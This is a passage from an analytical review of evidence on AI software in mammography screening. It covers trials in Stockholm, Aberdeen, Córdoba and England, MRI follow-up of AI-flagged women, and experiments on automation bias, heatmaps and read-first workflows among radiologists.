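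Panels in three of these studies treated such flags quite differently. For Stockholm and Germany, the table counts mammograms that only the AI flagged, while for Aberdeen it counts all mammograms in the extra review. The later analysis of the Stockholm panel's decisions covered fewer women, and its figures differ slightly from those in the table.

| Study | AI flags reviewed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
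|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Third-reader study, Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |

The German panel recalled about four times the share of AI-flagged women that the other panels did, but found hardly more cancers per flag. The comparison is loose because the software, thresholds and populations differed, and the numbers of cancers are small. Still, it gives little support to the idea that panels would find many more cancers by recalling more of the women the AI flags.

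An earlier programme in Hungary used much the same extra check. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* reports that the check found 24 more cancers, an increase of 7%, from 70 more recalls. In the extended pilot, the AI flagged 11.2% of examinations for review. Staff could not handle that many, so the service moved the software to a stricter operating point before going live, and the share fell to 7.4%.

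### Which parts of GEMINI were live

In the GEMINI study, AI raised detection in the clinic, but the cut in reading of almost a third was simulated. The study is often cited as evidence for both. Of the 17 workflows it assessed, only one ran in the clinic, an extra AI check after human reading at a single operating point. The researchers simulated the other 16, which were a stricter version of the extra check, five workflows in which the AI took over some of the second readings, and ten that combined an extra check with one of those five.

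The primary workflow was chosen before the study began. It combined the live extra check with a simulation of "triage negatives", in which the AI replaces the second reader only when the first reader's and the AI's results are both negative.

| Workflow | How tested | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Triage negatives | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
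| Both together (primary workflow) | Part live, part simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | Up to −31% |

The table shows why the recall rate hardly changed. In practice, the extra check sent 55 more women for tests. The simulation then removed a similar number of recalls, because many women whom only the second reader had flagged would never have had a second reading. On these figures, the service would have found just as many cancers without those readings. The gain in detection was therefore observed, while the saving in work and the steady recall rate are predictions.

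The prediction assumes that the first reader will make the same decisions without a second reader, and that people will read equally well when their workload changes. These are the same unknowns as in Stockholm.

The 31% saving also holds only if one person carries out each extra review. In the clinic two or three people did, which lowers the saving to 25% with two reviewers or 19% with three. The figure also excludes women whose mammograms the AI could not read. If they all continued to have two human readers, the 31% saving would fall to about 28% across the whole service.

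Other combinations would suit a service with different priorities. With a stricter operating point for the extra check, reviewers would have looked at 896 mammograms instead of 1,345, recalled 45 women instead of 55, and found 10 of the 11 cancers. Three combinations did better than normal double reading on detection, recall, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, with 33% to 36% fewer readings, but would have found slightly fewer cancers than the primary workflow.

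### Sending women for MRI instead

In Stockholm and Aberdeen, a panel judged whether the AI was right by re-examining images that other people had already passed as normal. Some of the cancers may not have been visible to anyone on those images. The ScreenTrustMRI trial at Karolinska University Hospital instead followed up normal mammograms that had high AI scores with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which finds many tumours that mammograms do not show.

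The AISmartDensity software has three parts, which estimate a woman's underlying risk, the chance that dense tissue is hiding a tumour, and how suspicious the image looks (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). A woman can therefore have a high score even when there is no particular spot for a radiologist to examine.

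*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software rated 4,555 (7.6%) of 59,810 women with normal mammograms as high risk. Of the high-risk women, 1,315 joined the trial. The researchers randomly assigned half to have an MRI scan and half to continue with ordinary screening.

In interim results from the 559 women who had the scan, radiologists saw something that needed further tests in 95, took biopsies from 71, and found cancer in 36, or 64 cancers per 1,000 scans. DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, found 16.5 per 1,000. Most of the Stockholm cancers were invasive, with a median size of 13 mm.

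The main results appeared at the end of November 2026. Over 27 months, the researchers counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women in the group without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 in the group with it. Given the size of the groups, that is roughly 17 women compared with three. The numbers are small, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide.

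The interim report suggests that a tumour found by the extra scan did not count as a failure, even if it was large. About a quarter of the tumours that MRI found measured 17 mm or more, and counting these would have produced more than three failures. This definition gives the MRI group some advantage, but interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

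Another possible bias is that women in the group without MRI presumably knew they had a high score. Some may have sought tests on their own or reported symptoms sooner, and any cancers found that way would have counted as interval cancers.

MRI avoids the weakest step in the extra check, where reviewers must decide whether to overrule two colleagues because the AI outlined tissue that looks normal. The scan provides new evidence. It also found about six cancers per 100 women scanned, compared with about one per 100 flags in Stockholm and Aberdeen. The women, software and thresholds differed, and the MRI trial's participants were volunteers, 19% of whom had a relative with breast cancer. Even so, the higher detection rate suggests that panels who see only mammograms may miss many of the cancers in the AI's high-risk group.

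Salim and colleagues plan a study that could test this directly. Radiologists would re-examine the normal mammograms of women with very high scores, to see how many of the MRI-detected cancers a second look could have caught for much less money.

Avoiding that second look would require many MRI scans. If England offered MRI to 7.6% of the 2.15 million women who attend screening each year, and all of them accepted, it would need more than 160,000 additional scans a year. In the trial, 35 women had a biopsy that found no cancer, about as many as had cancer. Only a third of invited women agreed to take part, and 16% of those assigned to MRI never had the scan. More women might accept a direct offer of MRI than a place in a trial with a 50% chance of a scan.

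Researchers estimated that the DENSE approach costs €37,181 for each additional year of life in good health. Salim and colleagues expect their approach to cost less because a larger share of its scans find cancer, but nobody has yet done the full calculation.

Overdiagnosis is also a concern here. MRI found 36 cancers, but the group that had it had only about 14 fewer early detection failures. Some of the remaining cancers would have been found, still small, on the next mammogram, and others might never have caused trouble. Gudmundsson reports that longer follow-up is needed to show whether the scans save lives, and that the software is still a research tool, not authorised for clinical use.

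### A British trial with nearly 700,000 women

The British government announced a much larger trial in February 2025. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) has £11 million in public funding and will test five AI systems at 30 sites, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The government said the trial would involve nearly 700,000 women and start that April. The Health Research Authority's *EDITH* summary gives a target of 660,000 women at 30 centres in England over just under four years, and lists the University of Warwick as the sponsor. The university's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*, revised in May 2026, tells women that the trial will test how AI can help trained NHS staff look for cancer in mammograms.

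EDITH is about six times the size of MASAI, so its overall comparison of screening with and without AI could detect a difference in interval cancers that MASAI was too small to confirm. Estimates for each of the five AI systems would be less precise, because an equal split would leave only about 130,000 women for each.

England screens women every three years, so a four-year trial would have only about a year to recruit everybody if the researchers want to count interval cancers over a full screening round. The three-year interval also gives missed cancers a year longer to appear than MASAI's two-year follow-up.

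## Can low-risk mammograms safely go unread by humans?

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, even those with the lowest AI scores. Removing that last reader would save much more work, but nobody could then catch a cancer that the AI scored too low. A Spanish trial measured how many cancers this would affect.

### What the Córdoba trial found

The AITIC trial followed a simulation by the same group on nearly 16,000 past examinations. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that AI could have cleared more than 70% of them without lowering sensitivity. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 31,301 women attending routine screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had standard digital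 mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis.

The study compared two strategies on each woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, examinations with Transpara scores of 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main counts.

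| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with human readers | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6%. Detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), enough to show superiority as well as non-inferiority.

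Recall did not meet the non-inferiority criterion, which allowed a relative rise of up to 5%. It rose by 14.8%, and the whole confidence interval (9.0% to 20.6%) lay above the margin. Some coverage misreported this result, including *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) and *Breast Imaging in Focus* (Bahl, 2026). The published percentages imply about 222 additional recalls, 30 of which found cancer.

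Nearly all the extra cancers and recalls came from standard mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same. The number of readings fell by 62.1% for standard mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis.

### How many cancers clearance lost

In AITIC, the AI both cleared some mammograms and supported the radiologists who read the others. Clearing a mammogram cannot find a cancer, so the gain in detection must have come from the AI-supported readings.

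Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers, of which the AI strategy alone found 54 and standard reading alone found 24. Of the 24 women whose cancers were found only by standard reading, the AI had cleared 11 as low risk. The other 13 had scores of 8 or more, so two radiologists with AI support had looked at their images, but they did not recall the women.

If Córdoba had cleared the same women but given its radiologists no AI support with the rest, it would have found 187 cancers instead of 198. That 5.6% fall is slightly more than the trial's 5% margin. The good overall result therefore depends on AI-supported reading, which a service could adopt while still having radiologists read every mammogram.

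*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page from Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. Comparing 24 to 54 is fairer and still favours the AI strategy.

Nine of the 11 cancers in the cleared group were on tomosynthesis examinations. Based on the workload figures, that is about 1.0 cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 cleared standard mammograms. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. The software may have been weaker on tomosynthesis, or the radiologists may have found more faint cancers there, leaving more for the AI to miss. In either case, the trial's evidence is stronger for clearing standard mammograms.

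Simulations on past examinations mostly suggest smaller losses. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the lowest-scoring 70% of Norwegian examinations contained 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian tomosynthesis study in which cutting human reading by about 70% would have missed 2.7% of cancers. These figures come from different software and populations, so they do not contradict Córdoba's 5.6%, but they show that a service cannot assume its loss will match another programme's.

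### What a paired trial can and cannot show

Two radiologists read all 19,917 examinations that the AI cleared, as part of the standard strategy. They found the 11 cancers the AI missed, so its mistakes did not delay those women's diagnoses. The clinic must also have acted on recalls from the AI strategy, since it could not otherwise have confirmed the 54 cancers that only that strategy found.

The count of 11 excludes cancers in the cleared group that the standard readers also missed. Clearance would make no difference to those women, who include many of the women with interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 19 of the 46 women with interval cancers had low AI scores at the earlier screen.

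AITIC cannot show what would have happened to the 11 women if nobody had read their images. Some of their tumours might have appeared as interval cancers, and others might have stayed small and undetected until the next screen two years later.

It also cannot show how radiologists behave when no human reads the low-risk examinations. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* lists the trial as open-label, so the radiologists using AI presumably knew that colleagues were reading the same women's images. That could have made them more relaxed or more careful.

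If a service let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reading, readers would see only the more suspicious third of examinations, with about 21 known cancers per 1,000 instead of eight. The radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* recalled far more healthy women when cancers made up a larger share of the mammograms they read. A similar effect may explain some of the extra recalls in Córdoba, but the AI's marks could also have caused them.

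### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

A fixed cut-off treats every low score as equally reliable. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands instead tried a rule that lets the AI decide only when its uncertainty is low. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes their simulation on 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, which used half of the data to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them.

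The AI first finds suspicious regions, then estimates the probability that each is cancer, and finally combines the results into a score for the examination. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the team compared eight measures of uncertainty. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, to see how much the answers vary. The best measure was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. If *p* is that probability, the usual formula is:

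entropy = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%, where the AI's output favors neither answer. It falls to 0.47 when *p* is 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 at 1% or 99%. Two radiologists read any examination with entropy above the chosen threshold, whatever its score. For examinations below the threshold, the AI's score alone determines whether the woman is recalled.

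The AI's assessments were classed as certain for 38.1% of examinations, so radiologists would have read the other 61.9%. This approach would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, with a recall rate of about 2.4% for both. The AI distinguished examinations with cancer from those without much better when its assessments were certain (AUC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87).

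Two cases show how the rule worked. A 67-year-old woman had a cancer that both radiologists wanted to investigate. The AI's score was too low for recall, but its uncertainty was 0.86, so her mammogram would still have gone to radiologists. The first radiologist missed a 52-year-old woman's DCIS, which was visible as calcifications. The AI gave her a low score with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so no radiologist would have read her mammogram. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the strategy would have missed in this way.

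By the formula above, an entropy of 0.57 corresponds, for probabilities below 50%, to a probability of about 14%, so "certain" is a fairly loose description. Entropy also contains no information beyond the probability. If the network gives a tumour a probability of 1%, the result is still classed as certain and normal. Averaging over dropout runs can help, because runs that disagree pull the mean towards the middle, but it cannot correct an error that every run repeats.

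Even so, the rule did much better than sorting by the examination score, which would have required radiologists to read 91.1% of examinations to keep the same results. One reason may be that the uncertainty rule also lets the AI recall women. The AI can then find some cancers that radiologists missed, which offsets those it wrongly clears.

This feature is also the hardest to accept, because AI alone would have decided 19% of the recalls. Removing it would add little to radiologists' workload, because those recalls amount to fewer than five in every 1,000 examinations. If radiologists read them too, the share of examinations they read would rise from 61.9% to about 62.4%. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* quotes a similar proposal from Verboom and colleagues, in which AI alone would handle only low scores with high certainty. Detection could fall slightly if radiologists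 then dismissed some of the AI's correct recalls, as the panel in Stockholm may have done.

The uncertain examinations had about as many cancers per 1,000 (8.6) as the certain ones (9.8), because the AI classed obvious cancers as certain along with obviously normal breasts. Radiologists would therefore not face the cancer-rich list that clearance produced in Córdoba, but they would lose most of the easy examinations, both cancerous and normal. The simulation could not show how this would affect them, and it used standard mammograms from one screening unit and one make of machine.

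### What a service gains when nobody reads

Clearing low-risk mammograms without a human reader does not improve detection, although one argument for it is that no reader can then be misled by a low score. Even a falsely reassured reader will find some of the cancers that the AI scored too low, all of which would be missed without a reader. Clearance does prevent false alarms among low-risk women, such as the nearly 1,900 among PRAIM's "normal" examinations.

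The stronger argument is that radiologists could spend less time on normal examinations and more on complex cases, further tests and patients, as Bahl suggests. The 63.6% figure overstates the time saved, though, because low-risk examinations are the quickest to read. AITIC's strategy avoided 39,834 readings. In an experiment without AI, Dutch radiologists took 25 seconds to read each low-risk mammogram. At that rate, the avoided readings would have taken about 280 hours.

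The 222 extra recalls would use up some of this time, because each one takes clinic time for further tests. The saving is about 75 minutes of reading per extra recall. The balance is better for tomosynthesis, which takes longer to read and did not produce more recalls in Córdoba.

A service could keep one reader for low-risk examinations, as MASAI did. ScreenPoint Medical reports that only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of the cases the AI missed, which matches ten of the 11. A single reader would therefore have found about six of them in 19,917 readings, or one per roughly 3,300. In the Dutch double-reading series, the second reader found one extra cancer for every 1,200 or so readings. Reading the low-risk group is inefficient by that standard, but it would still find some cancers, and a service with enough radiologists could reasonably keep doing it.

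Even those six might not all have been diagnosed in a programme with arbitration. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* describes the standard readings in Córdoba as independent and without consensus. An arbitration panel might have dismissed some of the cancers that only one reader had noticed.

### What a service loses

The main objection to leaving low-risk mammograms unread is that nobody can catch the AI's mistakes. Supporters can reply that human readers make more mistakes, since standard reading missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found, but that is a reason to give radiologists AI support, not to stop them from reading low-risk mammograms. The reason to let the AI clear those mammograms alone is that it frees radiologists' time, although it means missing a few cancers.

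Software errors may also be systematic, so the kinds of cancer an AI system misses matter as much as the number. Two radiologists often miss different things, but one AI system could make the same mistake on every similar tumour, perhaps including the same woman's tumour at her next screen.

The evidence is mixed. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that AI missed were mostly small, and radiologists tended to find them less suspicious than the cancers that people missed. Small tumours may still be treatable at the next screening round. But in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, an older Swedish study, clearing the lower-scoring half of examinations would have missed seven (10.3%) of the cancers found at screening. All seven were invasive, three measured 20 mm, and a panel judged six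 to be clearly visible. A stricter cut-off that cleared only 19% of examinations would have missed none.

A human reader also notices problems unrelated to the cancer score, such as a blurred image or one that leaves out part of the breast. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automated image quality checks and continuous surveillance of the AI in place before any service lets it clear mammograms without a human reader. Their trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms, who would still need human readers.

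Radiologists might also lose practice. They learn the range of normal breasts by looking at thousands of them, and an English reader with the minimum of 4,000 cases a year would have fewer than 1,500 left if AI cleared the same share as in Córdoba. A service could keep each reader at 4,000 by using fewer readers, but those examinations would include about 85 known cancers instead of 32, giving readers more practice with cancer and less with ordinary breasts. AITIC did not test whether that helps or harms them, because standard reading of every examination continued alongside the AI strategy.

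Public acceptance may be the most immediate obstacle. In an American survey of 518 patients, 71% preferred AI as a second reader and fewer than 5% were comfortable with AI alone, according to RSNA. Diagnostic Imaging's *Most Women Reject AI As the Only Interpreter of Their Mammograms* reports that 78% of women in an earlier Dutch survey were not comfortable with AI alone. Norwegian women preferred AI combined with one radiologist, and more named loss of human contact (30.2%) than a higher risk of missed cancer (25.4%) as their biggest concern, according to AuntMinnie's *Women with AI knowledge more willing to be in AI imaging studies*.

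Opinions may depend on how researchers word the question. HealthDay's *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation* (2026) reports that 74% of 924 patients accepted AI, but that figure combines those who would accept it alone with those who would accept it only as a second reader. Asking women about "AI alone" is also different from telling them that two radiologists will read any examination the AI does not consider low risk. The women in AITIC agreed to take part, but two radiologists still read their mammograms, so their consent is little evidence of whether they would accept having none. They cannot currently choose that in practice, since ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

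## Which safeguards reduce misplaced reliance?

AI's mistakes will sometimes mislead the people who read the mammograms it scores. Researchers have tried to reduce this by showing which part of the image influenced the AI, withholding its output until the reader has decided, displaying its confidence, and warning or training readers.

A safeguard has to reduce reliance on the AI's wrong advice specifically, because a reader who trusts the AI less overall will also dismiss more of its correct advice. Suppose the AI is right about 95 of every 100 mammograms, and a safeguard raises readers' accuracy by 18 percentage points on the five the AI gets wrong but lowers it by one point on the other 95. Per 100 mammograms, readers then gain 0.9 correct decisions and lose 0.95, so they are no better off.

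### The Milan heatmap experiment

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six breast radiologists in Milan to read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists read first without AI, then with its recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps that coloured the areas that most influenced the AI's output.

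The AI recommended a category similar to BI-RADS. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still believable. Sometimes the recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided, and sometimes it appeared afterwards and the radiologist could revise the decision. AuntMinnieEurope gives the counts for the altered recommendations:

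| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI first: reader followed the wrong recommendation | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI second: reader dropped a correct decision to match it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations they saw first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%, a difference of only seven readings. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair's rate fell to 20.0%, but the most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one case in six.

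When the recommendations were unaltered, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. These percentages do not directly measure harm to patients, because only some one-category shifts change a woman's care.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The Milan heatmaps came from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works on convolutional neural networks. These networks pass an image through many filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded in each part of the image. *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis* describes how Grad-CAM combines the grids:

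1. Choose the output to explain, such as the network's score for cancer.
2. For each number in each feature map, calculate the gradient, meaning how much the score would change if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each map to give the map a single weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Set any negative totals to zero and display the rest as colours over the image.

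If *A*ₖ is the value of feature map *k* at some position and *w*ₖ is the map's weight, then:

heat at that position = max(0, sum over all maps of *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At one position their values are 3 and 1, so the heat is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. At another their values are 0 and 4, which gives −0.8, so Grad-CAM shows no heat. The second position counted against cancer, but on the heatmap it looks the same as one that made no difference.

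A heatmap shows roughly which areas of the image supported the network's answer, but not which features in those areas did. The same red patch could result from a tumour's ragged edge, a harmless overlap of tissue or a flaw in the image. The heatmap's grid is also too coarse to pick out fine specks of calcium, and a map of a single view does not show how the network combined several views.

The colours on a heatmap may not cover the tumour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods. One study checked whether the hottest point lay inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion. With Grad-CAM it did in 41% of cases, and the figure was no higher among cancers that the network had correctly identified. Two related methods scored 30% and 35%, while a different kind of map in another study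 reached 64%. None of the 14 studies tested whether explanations helped readers make better decisions.

Radiologists still like explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British specialists were more willing to adopt a simulated AI for lung cancer when it gave any of three kinds of explanation. But a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so willingness to adopt a tool is poor evidence that readers will catch its mistakes.

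### Did the heatmaps really halve the errors?

The heatmap session always came last. By then the radiologists were seeing each mammogram for the third time and had already worked through a session in which 30% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They could have become better at the task or warier of the AI without help from the heatmaps. The study had no comparison group that repeated the second session without heatmaps, so it could not separate these effects from any effect of the heatmaps.

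The researchers created the errors by changing the category after the network had produced it, which may also have made the heatmaps more effective. If the heatmap still reflected the network's original output, a reader might have noticed that a red patch conflicted with a reassuring category. When a real network makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and is less likely to reveal the mistake. If the network misses a tumour completely, the heatmap may show nothing there.

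The study's raw counts and adjusted odds ratios are also hard to reconcile. When the wrong recommendation was shown first, readers followed it 65 times out of 180 without heatmaps and 32 times out of 180 with them, an odds ratio of 0.38. The adjusted model gave 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, not the observed 17.8%. When the recommendation came second, the raw ratio was 0.41 and the adjusted one 0.61 (0.48 to 0.78).

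Adjusting for differences between readers and between mammograms usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, so it is unlikely to explain the weaker result on its own. The model may also have adjusted for something else that changed between sessions, or used a different set of readings. Both calculations favour heatmaps, but the adjusted one suggests a reduction of about a third rather than a half. Neither can remove the effect of the fixed order.

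### What does reading first achieve?

Experts often advise radiologists to read the mammogram before looking at the AI's output. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the Milan researchers also suggest that radiologists read without AI first and write down their impression. Yet in the Milan researchers' own experiment, wrong advice had almost the same effect whether readers saw it before or after their own reading.

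The difference between 36.1% and 33.9% is four readings. Even if all the readings were independent, the data would be compatible with reading first lowering the rate by about 12 percentage points or raising it by about eight. The first rate may also include readers who would have chosen the wrong category even without seeing it first, whereas the second counts only readers who had given the correct answer and then abandoned it. Reading first may therefore have protected the Milan radiologists even less than the percentages suggest.

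Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders more directly in *Who Goes First?*, a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers with the image. The other group recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

The radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Those who saw the AI's answer from the start followed more of its mistakes but also more of its correct answers. They were only marginally more accurate, although the AI was better at the task than they were. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

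Reading before seeing the AI's answer thus replaced some automation bias with under-reliance. The radiologists may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* found a similar effect in mammography, where radiologists formed an estimate before seeing the image and then adjusted it to reach their final one.

It is less clear why the Milan radiologists revised so many correct decisions when the veterinary radiologists revised so few. A one-category change may feel like a smaller concession than changing a finding from absent to present, which is a plain admission of error.

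The best argument for reading first is that the reader searches the whole breast before the absence of an AI mark can reassure them, but neither experiment tested this. The nearest evidence comes from the experiment with nine Dutch radiologists, who found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when its marks appeared immediately than when they had to ask for them. This fits the argument, but the numbers are small, and the radiologists could ask for the marks before finishing their search.

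A reader who has searched the whole mammogram can still withdraw a correct recall after seeing the AI's output. GEMINI avoided this by withholding the output until the human decision was final. In ordinary decision support, recording the reader's first decision before showing the AI's output may help mainly by letting the service see which decisions the AI changed.

It is uncertain whether reading first takes longer. Conti and colleagues write that it does, and that it can increase false positives, while reading with the AI's marks from the start saves time and improves both sensitivity and specificity. But the two groups in the veterinary experiment took about equally long. Fogliato and colleagues also describe stronger measures, such as deliberately slowing the AI, which made people rely on it less but lengthened the task.

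American radiologists seem to prefer reading the images before seeing the AI's marks. *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* (Allegretto) describes a survey in which 66 of them chose between hypothetical AI tools. A statistical model of their choices gave a 92.5% probability of preferring marks that appeared after their own review, which does not mean that 92.5% of them wanted this order. The preference may not last once they use such a tool, because the veterinary radiologists who read first found the AI less useful than those who saw its answers from the start.

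### Explanations and warnings in a larger experiment

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) avoided the Milan study's problem with order by randomly assigning 92 radiologists to different groups. Each radiologist gave a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms, for 2,760 decisions in all. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions each radiologist could see were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

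The first part of the experiment tested explanations. One group saw only the AI's suggestion, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. In the second part, everyone had all the explanations, but some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. Overall, radiologists chose the correct category in 78% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

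The radiologists were wrong in 70% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. Teaching them to disagree more often, without helping them recognise when to do so, would probably have made them less accurate.

These results do not refute the Milan findings, partly because the heatmaps, unlike those in Milan, were drawn by hand by a senior radiologist. They show how readers respond to coloured areas rather than to the output of a real network. The radiologists also worked online on their own screens, and more than half normally read fewer than ten mammograms a week. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each made roughly 105 decisions with a wrong suggestion. The study would probably have detected a fall of 18 percentage points, as in Milan, but could easily have missed a fall of five or ten. Random assignment is still a considerable advantage, and the case for heatmaps is therefore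 weaker than it appears from the Milan percentages.

An earlier German experiment also gives little support for using heatmaps alone. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues showed four radiologists cropped images of 200 suspicious masses, 99 of them cancerous. Accuracy was 75.0% without AI and 75.3% with a heatmap. When radiologists changed their answer based on the heatmap alone, they were wrong 55% of the time.

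Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the radiologists also saw the AI's answer and the certainty it reported. All four said that the certainty affected their trust, and that a figure of 70% to 80% beside a plausible heatmap could change their minds. The experiment did not separate the effect of the certainty from that of the answer. Inaccurate certainty figures could also mislead readers further, for example if a network is often wrong when it reports 90% certainty.

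### Boxes, records and accountability

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested that readers might resist wrong advice better if they felt accountable for their decisions. An experiment with chest X-rays shows that accountability can also make readers resist it less. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times and decide who needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. A researcher had invented the AI's answers, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The table shows how five radiologists did on those 12 X-rays.

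| Condition | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists followed more of the AI's false alarms when they believed the patient file would show its answer. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when any disagreement would be recorded. Only accountability for contradicting the AI, not accountability for the diagnosis, would push a reader towards it. However, the difference was only about two readings in 40, and a pretend patient file carries none of the legal risk of a real one.

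The boxes seem to have helped radiologists catch cancers that the AI had missed, though not by pointing to the tumours, because the AI drew no box on an X-ray it called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, since the session with boxes always came last and the improvement was only two or three readings in 20.

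### Training and time to think

There is little evidence that training reduces automation bias, although nearly everyone who writes about the problem recommends it. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compared different introductory tutorials and different types of AI output in a simulation of lung nodule assessment. Neither significantly affected radiologists' assessments. Their confidence mostly rose after they saw the AI's recommendations, but they changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments.

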